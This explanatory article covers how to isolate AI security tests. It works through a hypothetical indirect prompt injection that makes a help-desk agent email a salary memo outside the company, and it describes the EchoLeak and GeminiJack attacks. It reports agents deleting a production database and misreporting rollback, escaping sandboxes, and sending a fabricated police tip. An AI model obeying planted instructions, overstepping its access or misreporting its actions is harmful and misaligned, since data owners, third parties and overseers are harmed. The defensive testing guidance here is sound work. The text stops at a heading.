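# Test environment controls for AI security testing: isolated data, frozen corpora and fixed model configurations

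## What an AI security test measures and why its conditions must be controlled

An AI security test is an attack that testers carry out on an AI system to find and measure its weaknesses. They write the kind of input a hostile outsider might write, feed it to the system and record how the system responds. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, distinguishes this from conventional penetration testing, which looks for flaws in ordinary software, and from performance validation, which checks whether a model does its intended job.

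Testers usually attack a separate copy of the system, called the test environment, which has its own data, tools and network. The live system, with its real users, data and connected services, is called production. A copy helps only if the testers control it, because an attack that succeeds in a careless set-up may do real damage, and a success rate means little if the system changed during the test.

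### A help-desk assistant and a planted document

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' IT questions. An employee asks how to set up the VPN, the encrypted connection to the office network, on a new laptop. The assistant searches the company's internal documents, puts the best passages into the model's input and writes an answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also send email, either to give the employee instructions or to pass a hard case to a technician. Because it uses tools and decides when to use them, it counts as an agent.

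The tester writes a document called "VPN setup for new laptops". Most of it is correct and ordinary, but one paragraph, in white text on a white background, contains an instruction for the assistant to look up a confidential salary memo and forward its text to an address outside the company. The tester adds the document to the collection, asks the VPN question as any employee might, and monitors the email tool to see whether the assistant sends the memo.

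The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it arrives in a document, without the user's knowledge. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such cases as a pair of tasks. Here, the user task is to answer the VPN question, and the injection task is to steal the memo.

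The company is invented, but real products have been vulnerable to similar attacks. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider only had to send an email. Copilot picked up the message through its normal retrieval, and hidden instructions made it write sensitive details into an outbound link. *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts that a Microsoft service then fetched the link without a click from anyone. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. GeminiJack is even more similar to the help desk attack. An expert quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) described it as content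 hidden in a shared document that could take effect during an ordinary employee search and silently send data out.

In EchoLeak, receiving mail and retrieving permitted documents were both normal behaviour, but the combination caused harm. A test therefore has to exercise the whole system rather than the model alone.

### One run, stage by stage

A run is one execution of a test case from a known starting state. The harness is the software that starts runs, supplies inputs and tools, records what happens and scores the result. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means. The help-desk run shows why, because something can vary at every stage.

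Before anyone asks a question, ingestion software extracts the text from the document, cuts it into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that allows search by meaning. Parsers differ in whether they keep white-on-white text. A cut in the wrong place can separate the malicious paragraph from the VPN advice that would have brought it up in a search. OWASP advises testers to send the planted document through the real ingestion route rather than paste its text into a prompt by hand. They should confirm that a search finds the document before they test whether the model obeys it, because otherwise they could mistake a parsing failure for the model's resistance to the attack.

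At the retrieval stage, the system runs a search based on the employee's question and takes, say, the five best passages. Whether the planted paragraph is among them depends on the wording of the question, the search settings, the employee's reading permissions and every other document in the collection. If the IT department publishes a better VPN guide on Wednesday, the planted paragraph may slip to sixth place, and the attack would then fail on Thursday even though the model is no safer.

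The software then assembles the prompt by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, the question, the tool descriptions and perhaps some earlier conversation. The order of these parts and the markers around the passages can differ between versions, and some systems insert the date. This step makes prompt injection possible, because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as a single input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes several common defences as attempts to overlay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not inherently distinguish between them.

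The model produces its output from the assembled prompt, either an answer or a request to use a tool. The output normally depends partly on chance, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and the software draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Outputs still differ when the temperature is zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint body run by ten governments and blocs. The guidance adds that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

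A model cannot send email by itself. It writes a tool call with a recipient and a body, which the surrounding software may or may not carry out. Permissions, address filters, a human approval step and the state of the mail server all affect the result. The tool's reply then goes back into the model's input and the cycle starts again. The assistant may have to search for the salary memo before emailing it, so a successful attack can pass through retrieval and prompt assembly twice, and a small difference early in two runs can lead to quite different steps later.

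Testers can easily forget that scoring, the last stage, also varies. OWASP gives an example much like the help desk, in which hidden white text in a support ticket asks for a database password. The example includes an exact check of whether the assistant called the password tool and whether any later action sent data outside. The equivalent check for the salary memo is whether the assistant sent an email containing text from the memo to the outside address. A tester who also counted blocked attempts, or emails with an empty body, would get a different number from the same runs.

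When no simple check can determine whether an attack succeeded, a person or a second model has to judge, and both make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. A judge with 80% accuracy on both systems still reports, on average, a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system and successes for failures on the second.

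### Why the result is a rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that meet the stated definition of success. If the memo gets out in 30 of 100 runs, the rate is 30%. The rate should be reported with the method of counting, because some studies give the attacker many tries at each goal and count the goal as met if any try works, which produces a higher number from the same system. When CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the average rate over five injection tasks was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. The model is old, but the effect will appear in any system whose behaviour varies from run to run and whose attacker can easily try again.

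Penetration testers seldom need to measure how often an attack succeeds. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. If the form is vulnerable, the same text will usually work again on the same version of the software, so the tester's report can simply list the steps. Some exploits depend on timing or memory layout and do sometimes fail. SQL injection also has a known fix, the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data separate. The NCSC sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

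After a fix, a penetration tester can rerun the old exploit once and learn a good deal from seeing it fail, but one failure teaches the help-desk tester almost nothing, because an attack with a 30% success rate fails in 70% of single runs even without a fix. OWASP therefore asks that findings about agents include how often they were reproduced, along with the steps.

One successful attack is enough for some purposes. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism adversarial testing that serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it aims to show a bad behaviour can happen. One recorded run in which the salary memo left the company shows that the route exists, and the company should close it. Tight control of conditions starts to matter for the finding when someone wants to compare this week's filter with last week's, or one model with another.

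### Containment and reproducibility

The controls on a test environment serve two purposes. Containment protects people, data and systems from the test, while reproducibility protects the finding from uncontrolled change. A test environment can achieve one without the other, but people tend to confuse them because a single control often helps with both. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated computing environment that limits what code or an agent inside it can reach. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science credits sandboxing with both reducing security risks and making evaluations more portable.

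Suppose the help-desk team builds a sandbox with a fictitious salary memo, a dummy mail server that delivers nothing, and no open connection except to the model's provider. The test harness, however, calls the model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. On Monday the attack works in 34 of 100 runs. On Tuesday the team rewrites the system prompt, and on Thursday the attack works in 12 of 100. No data has leaked and no employee has received a strange email, but the team cannot tell whether the drop came from the new prompt or from a change to the model between the two tests.

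In the opposite case, the team controls the test conditions but leaves the assistant connected to the live mailbox and the real memo. The harness calls a pinned model by its exact version identifier, and the team freezes the document collection, fixes every setting and restores the same starting state before each run. The assistant mails actual salaries to an outside address in 30 of 100 runs one week and 31 the next. The measurement is very consistent, but the test is itself a data breach. Escapes from test environments have already happened on a larger scale. PYMNTS noted in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that OpenAI models reportedly got out of theirs in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

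Poor containment can also spoil the measurement. If a technician replies to one of the odd emails, the reply lands in the assistant's mailbox, and the next run starts from a different state.

### Getting the same result again

"Reproducible" has no settled meaning in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so badges from 2019 and 2021 use the two words in opposite senses (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It is clearer to say what came out the same, which for an AI security test could be the individual run, the rate or the conclusion.

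To repeat a run exactly, the same planted document and question must produce the same text, tool calls and score. With a frozen collection and fixed settings, the search can return the same passages in the same order, and the software can build an identical first prompt. The model is the hardest part to repeat, for the reasons already given, and a team that rents its model from a provider cannot remove all of those causes of variation. The team can still keep a full record of the run, so that others can inspect what happened even if they cannot reliably reproduce it.

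A success rate is reproducible if a second batch of 100 runs under the same conditions gives a rate close to the first, even if individual runs differ. Statistics determine how close the rates should be. A well-controlled test can reasonably claim this kind of reproducibility, but the claim must specify the model version, settings, document collection and definition of success, because nobody can check the rate if any of these is missing.

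Another team can reproduce a test's conclusion in its own environment without reproducing the exact result. A second company builds its own assistant, with its own documents and search software, and plants its own version of the VPN guide. It measures 18% where the first company measured 30%. Both still conclude that a planted document can get confidential text out by email, and that restricting the assistant to internal addresses stops it. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) counts this as reproducing the experiment, even if the outcomes and analysis differ, as long as independent investigators interpret them in the same way. It also holds that variation between the experiments makes the conclusion more certain, whereas running the same program again on the same hardware shows only that "someone else pushes a button".

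That last remark slightly undervalues rerunning a test, which is how a security team finds out whether a fix worked. But it is right about the limit of what one team can claim. CAISI's experiments went somewhat beyond that limit. Its testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks in one simulated workplace and raised the success rate there from 11% to 81% on tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, for travel, banking and the chat program Slack. The conclusion therefore held across environments, but the team, model and testing framework stayed the same, so it is weaker evidence than an independent reproduction would be.

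Shared rules for this kind of testing are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, said that consistent practices for the validity and reproducibility of AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge", and the international network's July 2026 guidance does not cover adversarial testing. For now, the help-desk team can justifiably report that the attack works and how often it works in one described configuration. Other teams would need to test whether other assistants share the weakness, and even if their results agreed, they would not show how closely a test environment resembles production.

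## Keeping production data, memory and credentials out of the test

Copying production is the easiest way to make a test environment resemble it, but this exposes real data to the attack. Within a day, the help-desk team could clone the document collection, the assistant's mailbox, its stored notes about employees and the keys to its tools. The clone would include the real salary memo, which the attack is meant to extract.

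In Help Net Security's *Production data in testing is still common*, Erika Dean, head of security at the testing-software company Tricentis, says she has seen several companies test with live data, and that even financial and healthcare firms sometimes do. They did so because realistic fake data used to be hard to make. Software that validates US Social Security numbers, for example, needs numbers with exactly the right characteristics. Dean believes there is now almost always another way, though she has an interest in saying so because her company sells testing tools. She also points out that test environments sometimes have weaker controls than production, in which case the copied data is easier to steal than the original.

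### How live data gets out of a test

Unlike most ordinary software tests, an AI security test moves data even when the attack fails. If the assistant retrieves the real memo and then declines to email it, the memo's text has still gone, as part of the prompt, to the company that hosts the model. Dean's team turns away AI vendors that cannot say where data is stored, how long they keep it and whether they train on it. The help-desk team would need the same answers from its model provider, and from a second provider if another company's model judges the results.

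Meanwhile the harness has recorded the retrieved passages, the prompt and the output. After 100 runs the log may hold 100 copies of the memo, in a folder not covered by the payroll department's access rules, and testers will paste excerpts into bug tickets and the final report. Passwords and keys can leak the same way. According to the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, logs, test artefacts and finding reports can all capture the credentials a test uses.

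Some agents also have a lasting memory, made up of notes they write in one conversation and read in later ones. Suppose the planted VPN guide contains an instruction to remember that IT now wants copies of payroll documents sent to an outside address. If the test agent shares its memory with production, that note stays there after the test. When an employee asks about a payslip the following week, the assistant will already have the attacker's instruction in its input. AWS lists sharing memory between test and production among the common mistakes in agent testing.

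A test that uses live tools could also send real emails, change a customer's record, or pay an invoice if the assistant handles invoices.

### The Replit deletion

An agent can do this kind of damage without an attacker. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a database of executive contacts while working on a web app for the software investor Jason Lemkin, according to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. Lemkin was trying out the agent, not testing its security, in what NDTV called a 12-day coding experiment.

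Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing live code.

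The separation is the most important fix for testers. The agent's development session had access to live data, and adding hostile instructions to the same setup can only make it more dangerous. The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback. Testers should therefore use the state of the database and the tool logs to establish what happened, because the agent's own account may be false.

### What the older rules require

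Rules about test data are much older than AI agents. In Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security, control 8.31 requires organisations to separate and secure their development, test and production environments, and control 8.33 requires them to select, protect and manage test information appropriately.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* says the separation control only partly covers AI. In conventional software, the sensitive data is usually in production, and developers work with fake data. AI developers often need real data to train a model, so they also have to restrict access within the development environment. OWASP also wants the documents behind a RAG system to be protected like training data, because both affect the model's behavior. A cloned document collection therefore needs the same protection wherever it is kept.

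NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers the test environment and the use of live data in separate controls. Control CM-4(1) requires organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation. The separation must prevent test activity from affecting operations and operational information from accidentally entering the test environment. It can be logical rather than physical, but the organisation must then determine how strong the logical barrier needs to be. Control SA-3(2) requires organisations to approve, document and control any deliberate use of live data, and to protect the test environment at the same impact or classification level as that data.

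PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, has the most specific rules. Requirement 6.5 bars live card numbers from pre-production environments unless those environments have all the protections the standard requires for cardholder data. It also requires teams to remove test data and test accounts before a system goes live.

None of these rules bans live data from every test. SA-3(2) and PCI DSS both allow it if the test environment is protected to the same standard as production. That condition is hard to meet in an AI security test, because the protection would have to cover the transcripts, the model provider and every tool that the attack might reach. A related NIST control, CM-2(6), calls for the test configuration to mirror the operational one as far as practicable so that the results are representative, which the team can do without live data by keeping the same settings.

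### The Digi judgment

A leading case on test databases in European data-protection law is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. In April 2018, after a server fault, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy.

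In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed data on around 322,000 people, and he sent one line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, rewarded him, deleted the database and notified the Hungarian data-protection authority. The authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping identifiable data for nearly 18 months without a purpose. According to a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority also found that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach.

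Digi went to court, and the Budapest court asked the CJEU to interpret two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One of them, purpose limitation, bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected them. The CJEU held that this principle allows copying customer data into a test database if the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards. Digi had collected the data to perform subscription contracts, and errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had paid for, so the CJEU saw a specific link between the two purposes, but it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

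Storage limitation means keeping identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires. The Court held that an organisation may not keep the test copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi argued that it had forgotten to delete the database, but the Court called that irrelevant.

The judgment permits temporary, compatible testing on personal data, but it does not settle whether a company may copy its employees' salaries into a system that it then attacks. The company could argue that securing the assistant is closely linked to its reason for holding the data. But the test deliberately tries to disclose the salaries, which makes the possible consequences worse. The GDPR also limits personal data to what is necessary, and necessity is difficult to show if invented salaries would test the same weakness. Under the storage limitation principle, a team would also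 struggle to justify keeping real records so that it can repeat the test next year, whereas it can keep invented ones freely.

### Four substitutes for the salary memo

Suppose the memo contains a line about a payroll manager in Leeds. The help-desk team could replace it in several ways.

| Version | The line in the memo |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Jensen, payroll manager, Leeds, £61,400 |
| Masked | (name removed), payroll manager, Leeds, (salary removed) |
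| Pseudonymised | Employee 4471, payroll manager, Leeds, £61,400 |
| Synthetic | Tom Adeyemi, network engineer, Hull, £52,870 |
| Synthetic with a canary | Tom Adeyemi, network engineer, Hull, £52,870, payroll reference HR-7F3K-Q92M |

The team masks the memo by finding the sensitive values and overwriting them. This is simple in a database column but unreliable in free text, where a name may turn up in a file path or a forwarded email. The team can still use a masked memo to test whether the assistant finds the document, obeys the planted instruction and calls the email tool. It is a poor test of an output filter that looks for salary figures, because the memo no longer contains any, so the attack may succeed more often than it would in production. Any values the masking missed can still leak, along with the surrounding context. If Leeds has only one payroll manager, her job title and location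 identify her even without her name.

For a pseudonymised subset, the team takes a sample of real records, replaces each identifier with a code and stores the key elsewhere. Employee 4471 has the same code in every document, so the team can still test attacks that combine several files or try to read a colleague's record without permission. Sampling distorts retrieval because fewer documents compete with the planted one. The salary is still real, and anyone who has the key or knows who runs payroll in Leeds can identify the employee. The GDPR names pseudonymisation as a possible safeguard when an organisation assesses whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, but it still treats the records as personal data.

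Synthetic records are invented from scratch. They can have valid formats and plausible values, so they exercise the whole chain, including the filters. However, they tend to be too tidy. A real collection might contain five versions of the same policy, three of them out of date, and a search ranks the planted guide against all of them. Synthetic documents without this clutter can make the attack look easier or harder than it is.

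How much synthetic text can leak depends on how it was made. A script that combines made-up names and numbers has no real data to leak, but a language model trained on the real memos can reveal information about them in the text it generates, as Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *The Canary's Echo*. They trained a model further on film reviews or news articles, had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size, and tried to work out from the synthetic text alone whether a particular record had been in the training data.

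The best attack counted which words followed which in the synthetic text and checked whether those patterns made the target record unusually likely. Its chance of ranking a record from the training data above one from outside was 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These were close to worst-case conditions, since each target appeared 12 times in the training data and the attacker had four comparison models to calibrate against. The synthetic text rarely copied long passages verbatim. It mainly leaked whether a record was in the training data, which could still matter if the training file were a list of employees under investigation. The help-desk team can avoid the problem by generating its memos without showing the model any real ones.

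The last substitute is a canary, a unique marker planted so that its appearance elsewhere proves that data or access has crossed a boundary. It adds little realism, but it makes a leak easy to recognise and trace to one document. A canary can distort the test if it looks artificial, because a model might respond cautiously to a string labelled "SECRET TEST TOKEN" or leave a meaningless code out of its summary.

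Meeus and colleagues had a related problem with canaries they planted in training data. The more improbable a canary's text, the better the model memorised it, but beyond a point the synthetic data contained less trace of it. Canaries with a natural beginning and an improbable ending worked better. On the film reviews, the detection score rose from 0.67 to 0.76 when the first 30 of 50 words were natural. These numbers do not apply to an assistant that copies from a retrieved document, because it works differently from a model that writes from training. The design advice probably still applies, which means the odd string should go where a reader would expect one, such as in a payroll reference.

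### Why a copied index is a copy of the data

A team can replace every document and still bring the original data into the test by reusing the production search index. The index holds an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The database often stores the passage's text alongside the embedding, where an attacker can read it directly. Even without the text, an attacker can recover some of it from the embedding, a technique called embedding inversion.

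Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to the 2025 reproducibility study *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. The newer method, vec2text, works by repeated guessing. One model proposes a text from the stolen embedding. The attacker runs that text through the same embedding software, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the guess.

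Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied this to commercial products, with up to five revisions per text. They recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, counting only exact matches apart from capital letters and spacing. The figures for Mistral's product were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training the two attack models for the OpenAI product took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which is well within a serious attacker's resources.

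The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health prompts came from a public collection of questions, many similarly worded, rather than from medical records. Passages in a RAG index are usually much longer, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names or numbers survived. Their percentages therefore do not predict how much of the salary memo an attacker would recover, but they do show that an index is not anonymous just because it contains only numbers.

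*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains why multiplying all the embeddings by a secret factor, one proposed defense, does not protect them. The factor changes each vector's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by scaling every vector to the same length. Adding random noise obscures the text but also distorts the meaning that the search relies on, so the test would retrieve different passages than production does. Keeping the embedding software private is not a reliable defense either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an inversion attack designed for cases where the attacker cannot query the target model. The safe course is to delete the cloned index and build a new one from the substitute documents, with the same software and settings that production uses.

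### Separate memory, mock tools and short-lived keys

An assistant tested on clean documents may still be able to reach live systems through its memory and tools. AWS recommends a separate agent instance with its own memory store, tool endpoints and permissions. The help-desk team should not copy the production memory into the test instance, because it contains notes about real employees. The team can write a few invented histories instead of leaving the memory empty, since an assistant with no memories may behave differently from one that has served staff for a year. The team also needs to restore the same memory before each run.

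Each tool connects to a mock back end, which accepts the same requests as the real service but has no effect outside the test. When the assistant asks to send an email, the mock checks the recipient and body as the real mail server would, stores the message in a local outbox and returns a confirmation, so the assistant carries on as if the email had been sent.

An inaccurate mock can change the test result. If the company's mail server rejects attachments to outside addresses and the mock accepts everything, the test will report leaks that production would have blocked. A mock can also cause the test to miss leaks, for example by returning an error that no real server would produce and that makes the assistant give up. If a service offers its own test mode, as payment companies commonly do, it may be more accurate than a home-made mock. AWS accepts either kind when valid results do not require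 full production connectivity.

The remaining tools need credentials, which should work only in the test environment. AWS, which sells a secure vault for credentials, advises teams to keep them in one, replace them after each round of testing and check the access logs for unauthorised use. Replacing keys limits the damage if one ends up in a transcript, because it will no longer work by the time somebody finds it. A short-lived production key still gives access to production until it expires, so the test also needs a separate account. OWASP adds that tool credentials belong in a secret manager, not in configuration that the agent can read. The tool software can then fetch a key when it needs one, without putting it in the model's input.

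Before the first run, the team writes down which endpoints, tools and data stores are in scope and which are off limits. Afterwards, it checks the logs to confirm that the agent stayed within those limits. Network rules should also block access to anything off limits.

### The help-desk test with nothing real in it

To rebuild its test, the help-desk team lists everything the assistant can read and finds the salary memo, two disciplinary letters and a spreadsheet of bank details. It writes a synthetic version of each, with the same format, file type, permissions and approximate length. A small script generates fictional employees, and the team checks their names against the staff list in case any belong to real people.

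Each document gets its own canary. The memo's canary is the payroll reference HR-7F3K-Q92M, placed in a sentence where a reference would normally appear. The team records which canary belongs to which document and keeps that record outside the test environment, where the assistant cannot retrieve it. The team also plants a fake password in the spreadsheet. The password opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alert, so the team will learn whether an attack uses secrets as well as reading them.

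The team then rebuilds the index and searches the whole environment for each canary. The payroll reference should appear only in the memo and its index entry. If it is already in an old log or a second document, a later match would not show that it came from the memo.

Now the tester adds the VPN guide with its hidden paragraph and asks the usual question. After each run, a script searches for the canaries in the places where they could have ended up:

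- A match in the assembled prompt alone means that the assistant retrieved the memo but did not pass it on.
- A match in the mock outbox, in a message to the outside address, is a successful theft.
- A match in the agent's memory means that the secret could resurface in a later conversation.
- A match in any production log or mailbox means that the test environment itself has a hole, and the team should stop.

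The script has to search links as well as text, since EchoLeak carried its data out in a web address. It should also decode common encodings and ignore differences in spacing. A search for one exact string will still miss some leaks. Suppose the payroll reference reaches the outbox in 30 of 100 runs, and in four others the assistant writes that Tom Adeyemi earns £52,870 but omits the reference. The memo's contents leaked in 34 runs, but a search for the reference would find only 30. The invented names and salaries can serve as additional canaries if they are too distinctive to occur by chance, and a person can read a sample of the remaining messages for paraphrases.

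No employee's salary has left the payroll system, so the team can attach the full transcripts to its report, send them to the model provider with a complaint, or give the documents to another company that wants to try the attack on its own assistant.

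## Keeping test activity away from live systems

The rebuilt help-desk test contains no real salaries, but the machine that runs it may still be connected to the internet or to the rest of the company's network. An agent that follows hostile instructions could use that connection to reach systems outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during exercises about invented ones.

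The team layers its controls so that one mistake does not let a test reach live systems. It isolates the test machine, separates its network, blocks outgoing traffic, supplies local copies of any outside service the test needs, monitors each run as it happens and keeps a way to stop it.

### Choosing tool, host and network isolation separately

How much isolation a test needs depends on what the agent can do. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced free plugins for isolating tests in its testing framework, Inspect. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which announced the plugins, describes three kinds of isolation. Tool isolation limits which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the computer running the test. Network isolation controls which outside systems the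 agent can contact.

A team can set tool, host and network isolation at different strengths. The help-desk assistant has a search tool, a memory and a mock email tool but cannot run code, so tight tool isolation provides most of the protection and ordinary host isolation is probably enough. A coding agent needs a command line, so its testers have to loosen tool isolation and should strengthen host isolation to compensate. Both tests can run with the network closed.

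Testers can close the sandbox's network completely because the Inspect harness runs outside the sandbox and handles all contact with the model. When the model writes a tool call, Inspect receives it and sends the matching command into the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's provider.

This arrangement fails if a tool runs outside the sandbox. A web-search tool that runs inside the harness has the harness's network access. Some providers also offer search tools that run on their own servers, where the team's firewall has no effect, so the team has to switch these off in its requests to the model. AISI also acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own code.

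### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. The programs have their own files and see only their own processes, but they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. To reach the host, a program inside it would usually have to break the software that simulates the hardware, which offers fewer ways to attack than a whole kernel shared with the host. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory than containers, which matters when a team wants hundreds of runs. AISI's toolkit supports both, with Docker Compose for simple groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger ones and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests.

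Teams often weaken the isolation themselves, for example by sharing a host folder to make logs easier to collect. The isolation software also has flaws. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had its strongest models look for ways out of its research infrastructure, then contributed security patches to the Linux kernel and several widely used container and virtual-machine projects, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

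Deleting the machine after every run and building the next one from a clean image gives some protection against undiscovered flaws. Anything the agent left behind disappears, and the next run starts from a known state.

### A separate network with one monitored way out

An agent on an isolated host can still use the network. The team therefore puts the test machines on a network segment with no route to the office network or production, preferably in a separate cloud account, so that a mistake in one account's settings does not connect the test machines to live systems. Each run should also have its own segment, because two assistants under test could otherwise read the same mailbox and affect each other's results.

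Faulty boundaries inside the test environment can also distort the results. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to test how far models could get into a well-defended system. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first getting through the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models solved the exercise in every completed run, but they had a better starting position than AISI intended.

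Traffic that leaves the test environment is called egress. The safest rule blocks all of it. If the test needs some outside service, the team writes an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked, and sends the permitted traffic through a gateway. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The test machine looks up the destination's name on an internal name server, which answers only for names on the allowlist.
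2. The machine sends its request to the gateway, because the firewall drops anything that tries to go another way.
3. The gateway compares the destination with the allowlist, forwards or refuses the request, and records it in either case.

The name lookup in the first step needs as much care as the request itself, because it is also a message that can reach an outside server. On 20 September 2026, a misconfigured name server gave an OpenAI model web access during training in an environment that was supposed to be offline. IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, which dates the incident to 2 September, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October.

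An allowlist can also permit more than testers intend. A site that serves software usually accepts uploads too, and one that hosts documentation may also host a public discussion forum. The gateway can allow downloads and block uploads, but it must decrypt encrypted traffic to tell them apart. Any service that acts on the agent's output needs the same restrictions, because it can fetch a link that the agent wrote but didn't open, as happened in EchoLeak.

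OpenAI tested such exceptions after its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, then set AI agents to attack those services. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They were among the strongest models in existence, so a help-desk assistant would be much less likely to find the same vulnerabilities. Still, the result is a good reason to keep an allowlist short and to treat even a connection to a logging service as a real way out.

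### Local copies of outside services

Most tests that seem to need the internet need only a few things from it, such as software packages or reference pages. A local mirror supplies these from a server on the test network. A separate machine, which the agent cannot reach, downloads the approved files, checks them and copies them to that server. The agent can read from the server but cannot write to it, and its requests never reach the original site.

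In October 2026 OpenAI replaced the live web with a stored version in the training of its most advanced models. TechCentral.ie reports that the isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing processes still need outside connections. It also reports that Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

A mirror has to include the packages the task needs, or the agent may fail because one is missing. The mirror's log of failed requests shows which files to add and when an agent is looking for something the task does not require.

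### Monitoring a run and stopping it

Monitoring tends to fail because nobody is looking at the right moment. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures between July and October 2026 in which four AI companies reported agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

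Dangerous actions are hard to identify by their content when the test itself consists of attacks. Irregular, a security company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that ordinary monitoring software flags most of what a model legitimately does in such a test, so the few dangerous ones get lost among the alerts.

Monitoring the boundary avoids much of this difficulty. If the network is supposed to be closed, an automatic rule can flag any attempt to contact an outside address without judging its content or the agent's intentions. The same rule is useless if the team has allowed general internet access, because ordinary traffic looks like the traffic the team wants to catch. The monitor should store its records where the agent cannot change them.

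A stop mechanism has to do more than tell the agent to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents have lost access to their systems and are no longer doing anything, including when several work together. In practice, the team would cut the network, revoke the test credentials, save a copy of the machine for investigators and then shut it down. Ending the agent's main process first could leave a scheduled job running or a queued email waiting to be sent, and deleting the machine before copying it would destroy the evidence.

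### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

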